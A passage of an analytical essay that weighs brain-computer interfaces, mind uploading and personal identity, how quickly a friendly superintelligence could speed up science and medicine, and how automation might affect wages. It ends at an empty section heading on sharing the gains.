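A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up signals from nearby neurons. When Arbaugh thinks about where a cursor should go, software translates the signals and moves the cursor.

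Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Seven of them had their operations at one London hospital within three months (UCLH, 2026). By November the company had more than 30, and *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reported that American regulators had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can provide the main evidence for approving a device. Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the regulators have not approved the implant itself.

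Engineers measure the speed of an interface in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Neuralink reports that able-bodied people using a mouse manage about 8 to 10, and that several of its participants have reached that range, including one who passed 10 in his first week. It also reports that others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's target as 140 words a minute, the speed of conversation.

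An academic trial called BrainGate2 has achieved faster communication with fewer electrodes, so their placement can evidently matter as much as their number. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and other people find his speech very hard to understand. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that a surgeon implanted 256 electrodes, a quarter of the number in Neuralink's implant, in a region of his brain that coordinates speech. Over nearly two years at home, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute.

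Better software helps too. Neuralink has collected over 50,000 hours of recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how engineers trained a model on one participant and transferred it to another, leaving 99% of it unchanged. The model outperformed the second person's existing decoder. If this works widely, each new patient will make the device better for the next.

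Neuralink's rivals are trying several other methods:

- **Blackrock Neurotech** has worked on implants since 2008. Sacra puts the number of people with its electrode arrays at over 30.
- **Paradromics** claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant in Paradromics' *Clinical Study*. This is the company's benchmark for the device, and shouldn't be read as the speed at which a patient can communicate.
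- **Merge Labs**, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Inc. Russia reports that it hopes to reach billions of neurons, and that in 2017 Altman called a merger the best scenario for human survival alongside superintelligent AI.
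- **Subsense**, which Kurzweil now advises, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would travel to the brain and respond to magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic reports that the company has done some experiments on mice, and that the cap it displayed was a mock-up that didn't work.

Harrell and Arbaugh have benefited greatly from regaining abilities that most people already have, but this doesn't show that an implant can make anyone more intelligent. A healthy person who could move a cursor slightly faster wouldn't be better at mathematics. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe. Such an implant would have to offer a healthy person something she couldn't get by asking an AI on her phone.

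### How wide would the link have to be?

The link between the brain's two halves, about 200 million nerve fibres, is a rough standard for merging a person with a machine. When surgeons have cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, each half has sometimes acted on information that the other lacked, almost as if there were two people. So a link of about this size can help join two large thinking systems into one mind.

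The corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, has about 200 million fibres, roughly 195,000 times as many as the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant. If each fibre carried only one bit per second, the corpus callosum would carry 200 million bits per second, or 20 million times the roughly 10 bits per second that a fast Neuralink user expresses with a cursor. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the electrodes pick up more than the user deliberately expresses. A merger might also work with fewer connections, since some people born without a corpus callosum still have unified minds.

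Going from 1,024 channels to 200 million would take between 17 and 18 doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace the doublings would take more than 120 years, but at one a year they would take about 18. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* describes a Neuralink plan for more than 25,000 channels by 2028, which would require at least one doubling a year. The link would also have to send signals into millions of chosen neurons, which is a different task from reading an intention to move a cursor.

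A high-bandwidth link to an AI might still be of little use to the brain we have. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game. If that is the speed of deliberate thought, the brain could use very little of the link's capacity. Kurzweil can reply that he wants to add new cortex, which might not share the limit. But then most of the new thinking would happen outside the slow, deliberate part of the mind, which might not be aware of it.

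### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for a link by running the entire brain as software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the field into the study of brain activity, the mapping of brain structure, and simulation. Building an emulation would draw on all three:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
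2. **Reconstruction.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes.
3. **Simulation.** Programmers give each neuron an equation that determines when it fires, and connect the equations according to the map.
4. **Validation.** Researchers compare the simulation with recordings from living brains and with the animal's behaviour.

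A common equation for a simple neuron is:

τ · dV/dt = −V + I

V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the combined input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero. If the threshold is 10, a steady input of 8 makes the voltage level off at 8, so the neuron never fires, while a steady input of 12 makes it fire repeatedly.

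The example also shows why a wiring map isn't enough. If the map makers misjudge the strength of a few synapses, a neuron that should be silent may fire constantly. A microscope image shows a synapse's location and size, but only roughly indicates its strength. It also leaves out much of the chemistry that changes how neurons respond and learn. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and forty years later they still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

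Maps and simulations have nevertheless become much larger:

| Project | Size | What researchers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 neurons | Wiring map of the nervous system |
| Adult fruit fly brain, 2024 | about 139,000 neurons | Complete wiring map |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord, 2025 | about 166,000 neurons | Complete wiring map |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | over 200,000 cells | Wiring map of a fragment, with recordings of activity |
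| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | about 9 million neurons | Simulation |
| Fudan University's "digital brain", 2024 | 86 billion neurons | Simulation |

The last simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but it isn't an emulation of anyone. Nobody has a neuron-by-neuron map of a human brain, so the team estimated the connections from brain scans that show only large bundles of fibres. The fly simulations are far smaller but much closer to emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, and his colleagues built a simple model of the fly's brain from its wiring map. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions. However, the model didn't learn and was far from a complete emulation of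 a fly.

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. Between 1986 and 2025, the largest complete map of a nervous system grew about 550-fold, doubling about every four years. At that rate, a map of a human brain would take about another 80 years. Storage is also a problem. In 2024, researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex collected 1.4 million gigabytes of images, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. Better microscopes and AI that needs no human correction could shorten the wait considerably, and a friendly superintelligence might shorten it far more. But if uploading depended on a friendly superintelligence, it would come after a good singularity and couldn't be the route to one.

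### Would it still be you?

Suppose engineers solve all of this, and a clinic scans Maya's brain without damaging it. The clinic then switches on an emulation that remembers her childhood and her walk to the clinic that morning, while Maya sits in the waiting room. If a nurse offered to kill her painlessly, on the grounds that she now lived in the computer, she would surely refuse. But a scan that destroyed her brain would leave the same emulation and the same dead body. It is hard to see why Maya would survive the destructive scan but not the nurse's killing, when only the order of events differs.

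This is the duplication problem. If Maya is the same person as both copy A and copy B, then A and B must be the same person. They aren't, since A can be bored while B is enjoying a concert. So being an accurate copy of Maya can't be enough to make someone Maya.

Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same whether you store it on a floppy disk or a USB stick. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that the comparison reduces experience to a data format. The comparison also hides the duplication problem. If you copy a picture and delete the original, you lose nothing because the files are interchangeable, but someone whose mind is copied would care a great deal whether she is going to be the original or the copy.

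Backups raise the same problem. Nautilus asks who you are if part of your identity is in the cloud and someone can restore it to a new body after a fatal accident. If Maya dies on Tuesday and a technician restores Monday's backup, the new person will think she has lost a day. The duplication problem leaves open whether she is right, or whether Maya is dead and the new person is a copy.

The best argument that Maya could survive comes from Chalmers's 2010 paper, which also set out the proportionality thesis. Suppose that doctors replace 1% of her brain each month with circuits that do the same job. She stays awake and notices no difference. After one month she is surely still Maya, and if a 1% replacement never ends a person's existence, she is still Maya after a hundred months, when no neurons remain. Chalmers considers this the safest way to upload. He adds that the doctors could do it faster,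 over hours or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which she would begin to die. This suggests even an instant upload might preserve her.

The argument has the same weakness as the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but after enough removals the heap is gone. Perhaps each replacement destroys a little of Maya. The problem of duplication also returns if the doctors keep the neurons they remove and reassemble them at the end. One woman would then have Maya's original brain and another would have her uninterrupted stream of experience, and each would have a good claim to be Maya. But if the doctors discard the old neurons, most people would find it easier to accept that Maya survived than to name the month in which she died.

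The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons moving each half of a man's brain into a different body. If only one half survived the operation, we would say that the man had survived, since people do live with half a brain. If both halves survived, he couldn't be identical to both of the resulting people, but Parfit thought it absurd to count this double success as a failure as bad as death. He concluded that what matters when we want to survive is that someone in the future has enough of our memories, intentions and character, and got them from us, whether or not that person is identical to us.

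If Parfit is right, an accurate emulation gives Maya most of what she could reasonably want, even if it isn't strictly her. This is less comforting than it seems, because he thought dying and leaving a replica is about as good as ordinary survival partly because ordinary survival is less than we suppose. In his view, no deep further fact makes tomorrow's person you. Pearce, who opposes digital uploading, also doubts that there are lasting selves.

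Parfit's view also makes survival a matter of degree, which is important for anyone who hopes to grow without limit. A posthuman who keeps 90% of her memories and traits from each decade to the next will have less than one part in 30,000 of the originals after a thousand years. She would still be linked to the original person by an unbroken chain of overlapping memories, which Parfit allowed might be enough. Someone who cares about keeping her particular loves and projects may reasonably want more.

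On the biological view, Maya could not survive as software. Eric Olson defended this view in *The Human Animal* (1997), arguing that each of us is a living organism. The human animal in Maya's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Maya were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, which seems implausible. An animal can't become a computer program, so an upload would be at best a very good imitation of Maya after her death.

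The usual objection to Olson's view is that if surgeons put Maya's brain into another body, most people would say that she went with the brain rather than staying with her old body. Olson has to treat this intuition as a mistake. On his view, it is easier to argue that Maya would survive the early steps of Kurzweil's scheme than that she would survive uploading, because an animal with an artificial cortex is still an animal, much as it would be with an artificial hip. She would live until her body died, however much of her thinking had moved elsewhere.

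Sarosiek objects to uploading because she thinks that we find meaning in the world through being fragile and having something to lose, and that a mind without a body would compute but no longer understand. This is a serious worry about a mind with no senses and nothing at stake, but designers could give an emulation a robot or simulated body that could feel and come to harm. To rule out that solution, she would have to explain why the body must be living tissue.

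### Would anyone be there?

The identity question assumes that the emulation has a unified mind, which Pearce thinks no digital computer can have. His main reason is the binding problem, which is to explain how separate brain cells produce a single experience. When you watch a red ball roll past, different cells respond to its colour, shape and motion, but you experience one ball. Even if each neuron has a speck of experience, Pearce argues, billions of specks wouldn't make one mind, any more than the population of China would become a single subject by holding hands.

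He therefore turns to quantum states, which can form a whole that physicists can't describe as a set of separate parts. An ordinary digital computer doesn't compute with such states, so in his view it would contain only "mind dust", however well it imitated Maya.

Most functionalists think that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in processing information, so the same state could occur in neurons or in silicon. Brains and computers are made of the same kinds of particles, and functionalists see no good reason to think that only one arrangement of them can be conscious. Pearce replies that they can't claim both that consciousness is identical with a computation and that the computation generates it, since nothing generates itself. He is right about the wording, but a functionalist can stop using the word "generates". It is harder to explain why any computation should feel like something.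 Pearce doesn't explain this, because he starts by assuming that experience is built into matter.

Chalmers uses the same gradual replacement to support the functionalist conclusion. If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, Maya will go on saying that she sees a bright red ball. Suppose she has no experience by the end. Her experience either vanished all at once, when the doctors replaced one particular neuron, or faded. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only the faintest pink and sincerely insisted that it was bright red, though nothing was wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he thinks her experience would probably stay the same. Sarosiek cites Chalmers as an ally because Chalmers denies that anyone can explain consciousness purely in terms of computation. But Chalmers also thinks that the laws of nature make any system with the right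 organization conscious.

Pearce could answer that the chips wouldn't do the same job. He insists that consciousness has physical effects, since otherwise we couldn't talk about it. If quantum binding helps people recognise objects, an emulation that left it out should make strange mistakes that researchers would notice during validation. But an emulation that also calculated the quantum effects might behave perfectly and still, on his view, have no mind, and no test of its behaviour would reveal this.

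Pearce proposes another test, looking for the quantum states in the brain with instruments more sensitive than any we have. He expects the states to match the objects a person is seeing, while most scientists expect only noise. The states would last about a trillionth as long as a nerve impulse, so it is hard to see how they could affect what neurons do. His theory is probably wrong, but the binding problem is real, and functionalists haven't explained consciousness either.

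### Which hopes depend on the answers?

Many kinds of optimism can do without uploading altogether, and those that rely on it need different things to be true:

| The hope | Must software be conscious? | Must the person survive the change? |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly AI cures biological people | No | No |
| Emulated scientists speed up research | No | No |
| The future contains vast numbers of happy software minds | Yes | No |
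| People extend their living brains with computers | Only if the outside part is to share in the experience | Yes |
| People escape death by uploading | Yes | Yes, or Parfit must be right that it doesn't matter |

Someone who hopes for emulated scientists still has a moral reason to care whether the emulations are conscious. A laboratory that ran a million copies day and night and then deleted them would just be using software if they weren't conscious, but it might be committing a terrible crime if they were.

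Whether uploading is worth the risk depends on the alternatives. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that it is a bad gamble, because a civilization that could upload people could probably also keep their bodies healthy for a very long time. Suppose medicine offers Maya 1,000 more years, while uploading offers 10,000 if it works and none if it doesn't. If she cares only about the expected number of years, she should upload only if she thinks her chance of surviving is above 10%. If she has one year to live and medicine can't help, any chance above one in 10,000 is enough.

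Someone deciding whether to upload her mind couldn't learn much about her chances of survival by asking people who had already done it. An accurate emulation would remember choosing to upload and would report that the procedure had worked, even if the original person had not survived and the emulation felt nothing.

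## How much could a friendly superintelligence achieve, and how quickly?

The most popular hope for a good singularity is that a friendly AI would cure diseases and slow ageing. People could otherwise stay as they are, without merging with a machine or uploading their minds to one. Whether this would help anyone now alive depends on how fast the AI could do it.

The most detailed optimistic answer is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run experiments by directing people and robots. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

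### What does more intelligence buy?

Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, so its marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei wants us to ask the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent mind:

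- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely lets you see only ten days further ahead.
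- People have laws and habits. An AI that respected them couldn't skip a legally required trial or force a drug on patients who distrusted it.
- Physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light, that no amount of thought will change.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually. For instance, it might help build a bigger particle accelerator or invent a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. Optimists disagree mostly about how long this would take.

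In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) is less careful about the limits. He suggests that by 2035 we might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. But Amodei uses particle physics as an example of a field where a superintelligence might do little better than we do until it had more data, and Altman doesn't explain how it would make progress without it. He calls the singularity "gentle" because people get used to each wonder as it arrives, and in the 2030s they still love their families and swim in lakes. That may be a good description of how rapid change would feel, but it doesn't help us estimate how soon medicine would improve.

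### Why ten times as fast?

Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit chosen genes. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
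- Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
- Small projects that nobody thought promising produced many of them, so money can't have been the main constraint.
- Most don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some experiments have to follow others, and few go right the first time. He is very sceptical that we could get a century of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

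The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data, which is on Amodei's list of limits. The biologists who noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 had no way of knowing what it was for. Over the next 25 years, other scientists sequenced many more genomes, found that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and showed in experiments that bacteria use it to defend themselves. A genius in 1987 might have guessed some of this, but would have needed much of the same data to confirm it.

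A discovery also takes time to become a treatment. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen places, and regulators first approved a CRISPR therapy in late 2023. If that 11-year gap persisted, even ten times as many discoveries would reach almost no patients within Amodei's decade. His forecast therefore also requires faster trials, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through them in about a year.

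At least one of his forecasts goes beyond a century of ordinary progress. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend six thinking and four running experiments and trials. An AI that thought ten times as fast would reduce the six years to about seven months, and the project would take 4.6 years. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take four years, so it would run only 2.5 times as fast. The general formula is:

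speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of time researchers spend thinking, and s is how many times faster they think. When p is 0.6, even an infinite s gives an overall speed-up of only 2.5 times. To reach Amodei's factor of ten by faster thinking alone, researchers would have to spend at least 90% of their time thinking.

Optimists reply that there are ways around the other four years, such as running projects in parallel. A company that used to finish one drug in ten years could finish 25 in the same time if thinking were instantaneous and it ran ten projects at once. It would need ten times as much laboratory space, and patients would still wait four years for a particular drug. Parallel work also doesn't speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last.

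Better simulation could replace some experiments. If it made half of the four years unnecessary, the whole project would take two years, a fivefold speed-up. The best precedent is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Nobody has a comparable collection showing what thousands of new drugs do to a whole human body, and building one would take years of experiments.

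Finally, clinical trials might shrink. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. His argument fits a common rule of thumb that each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs 25. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

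Small trials are worse at finding rare harms, though. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 25 people has a 97.5% chance of seeing no deaths from it. Slow diseases also take a long time to study. A trial testing whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later would have to run for twenty years, even if it needs very few patients, unless scientists find an early sign of the disease they can trust.

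### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to calculate how much extra research would produce a century of technical progress in ten years. They use this equation:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The exponents reflect the two obstacles in Ord's model, crowding among researchers and ideas that get harder to find. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Over the past century, research effort grew by about 4% a year, which in this model makes technology grow by 1.25% a year.

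For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then keep growing by 40% a year, because the problems get harder ten times as quickly. After ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has caught up with the human total, which makes a ten-million-fold increase in a decade. (One passage mistakenly gives the figure as ten billion.) Technology would become about 50 times as advanced, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the present pace.

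So far the equation includes only thinking. When they add physical work, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and laboratories and technicians a weight of 0.3. If thinking increased 10,000-fold while laboratory work stayed the same, research effort would rise by a factor of 10,000^0.7, or about 630. The same increase in thinking would make the drug project just under 2.5 times as fast.

The two results differ so much because MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation assumes that enough thought can always make up for a missing experiment, while the drug example assumes it never can. The truth surely lies between them and varies from field to field. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable equation, in which research becomes harder to divide up as the number of researchers grows. A ten-million-fold increase then speeds progress up only about 13 times, even before accounting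 for problems getting harder. They concede that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clearly the result, but they still consider it more likely than not.

They also point out that fast progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. Even with no progress in medicine, we could have a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and other theoretical fields advanced quickly enough. This makes their forecast easier to believe, but it could also come true without any new cures. Amodei makes a different and harder claim, because he predicts a century of progress in biology itself.

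Physical work could grow too, if robots did it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and works five times the hours. It does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs perhaps $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. Owners who spent all the profit on more robots could double their fleet in that time. The calculation assumes a robot as capable as the worker, but they say today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Robots might eventually build laboratories very quickly, but experiments on ageing in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

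Society might also struggle to keep up. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Altman is confident that people can adapt to almost anything. Amodei suspects that the pace he forecasts is already close to the fastest a society could absorb without severe turbulence.

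### What did AI add to science in 2026?

If AI speeds up thinking, mathematics should benefit first, because a proof needs no laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes a faulty proof very unlikely, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Checking those results is now the slow part, and it may take human mathematicians months.

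By late November the claims had become much larger. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A result this important needs more support than a newsletter, but if number theorists confirm it, it would show that AI can do more than speed up routine mathematics.

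The evidence from biology is more mixed. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how Anthropic set copies of Claude to search genetic databases for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One copy of Claude, looking at viruses that infect bacteria, noticed a string of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents took 21 hours to do a search that would take an expert weeks or months.

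A biologist in Copenhagen, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, soon said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that they had found the repeats and a partner protein more than a year earlier. They hadn't published, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any users' transcripts. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

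If Mestre is right about the dates, humans made the discovery first. The case would then show that AI can search much faster than people, but not that it can find things they would have missed. The speed also applies to only one step. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring and announced the result in September, so the 21-hour search took up a tiny part of the project's time. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologist Aaron Engelhart says the preliminary results are very interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing.

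Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes Anthropic's next project, in which laboratory work was even more important. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped structures in animal cells, and their function has puzzled biologists since 1986. With Claude's help, researchers searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria and their viruses. They put candidate genes into living bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte was not surprised by the search result and considered the experimental confirmation the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to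 Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

Claude has also designed small proteins that stuck to 14 of 15 chosen targets in an Anthropic experiment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This is a high success rate for an early step in making a drug, but most molecules that get this far never become medicines.

Software is a cleaner test of the bottleneck because it needs no cells or patients. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads had not risen to match. If we treat the 180% rise as coding becoming 2.8 times as fast, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work of a release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by at most 56%.

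This calculation is rough, because activity isn't the same as speed and 180% was the top of the range. An optimist can also argue that AI will learn to do the testing, reviewing and planning that now hold up releases, which is plausible for software. But the missing downloads suggest that demand for more programs is limited too.

### Medicine and ageing

In medicine, testing a drug can already take longer than designing it with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. This took about 18 months and produced a candidate in early 2021, but the company didn't have results from a phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works, until late 2024. Over 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams a day gained an average of 98 millilitres in the amount of air they could forcibly breathe out, while those on a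 placebo lost 20.

The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, and just 18 of them took that dose. Regulators normally require a larger phase 3 trial before approving a drug. By late 2024, testing had already taken about two and a half times as long as discovery. Even if the AI had found the drug instantly, the project would have reached the same point only 1.4 times as fast.

Ageing is harder still. Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to 150, partly because average life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, rather than doubling the lifespans of people who would already have reached 75. He acknowledges the difference but trusts the long-run trend. He notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts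 make longer human lives seem possible, but they don't show which treatment would work in people.

Researchers have only begun to test rejuvenation in humans. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to start a phase 1 trial of a gene therapy meant to return damaged eye cells to a more youthful state. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, so success would not show that the treatment slows ageing in the rest of the body.

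To make progress within a decade, researchers would need a biological marker that quickly showed whether a treatment was slowing ageing. Amodei thinks this may be the most important missing tool. The marker would have to track lifespan reliably, since a drug might improve it without lengthening anyone's life, much as hair dye hides grey hair. Scientists would also have to check the marker against lifespans, which takes decades in humans. Amodei accepts that we might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not know it. A 60-year-old who took the right drug tomorrow would not turn 150 for another 90 years.

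## Who would share the gains, and who would govern?

A drug that doubled the human lifespan would help only the people who could get it. The optimistic case assumes that nearly everyone could, including people whose jobs machines had taken over. It also assumes that whoever controls the machines won't use them to rule everybody else.

### Can wages survive automation?

Most working people live on wages. The labour share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits, while most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and land. Suppose that AI raises output a hundredfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 1%:

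| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 10,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 1% |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 9,900 |

Total wages rise by two-thirds, although income from capital rises nearly 250-fold. Workers end up richer than before and much poorer than the owners.

If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 1%, output would have to grow 60-fold to keep total wages from falling. If output had grown only tenfold by then, total wages would have fallen by five-sixths. Workers could therefore be poor for years even if they eventually ended up better off.

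A much milder version of this has already happened. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Output had to grow by only 16% to offset the fall, and it more than doubled. The paper estimates that further automation would still raise average wages but also increase inequality, because relatively few people own most of the capital.

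Whether wages keep rising depends largely on how easily firms can replace people with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, firms use about 2% more AI per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of AI. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), adding AI lowers workers' share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is a third, that threshold is 3. With the model's standard settings, 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by 1.38%.

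As AI improves, it should become a closer substitute for people, which would raise σ. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers the extreme case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, no employer would pay her more than $40 an hour. Output keeps growing as people add computers, but wages level off and the labour share approaches zero. In the example above, if output rose another tenfold while wages stayed level, the labour share would fall to 0.1%, but workers would be no poorer.

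Wages could still settle at a low level. If better software did the accountant's work with a tenth of the computing power, and nothing else changed, her maximum pay would fall to $4 an hour. Restrepo also thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will be more useful elsewhere, for instance in reducing existential risks (Fortune, 2026). This might keep people in work, but it wouldn't ensure good pay.

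Other models give different results for workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can persist even as automation approaches 100% of tasks, if people become productive enough at the few tasks left or there is enough capital to support them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that wages can stagnate even when human and machine work depend on each other, which would normally help workers. In that model, the economy shifts towards tasks that produce little data, so machines that learn from data don't improve enough to keep raising wages.

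These results concern total or average wages, which can rise while many people earn nothing. If half the workers in the hundredfold example lost their jobs, the other half would earn 3.3 times as much as before. Owners whose incomes had risen 250-fold could also outbid everyone else for land, even if food and medicine became very cheap. Average wages may not fall, but an optimist who wants abundance to reach nearly everyone needs a way to distribute it besides wages.

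### How could people share the gains?

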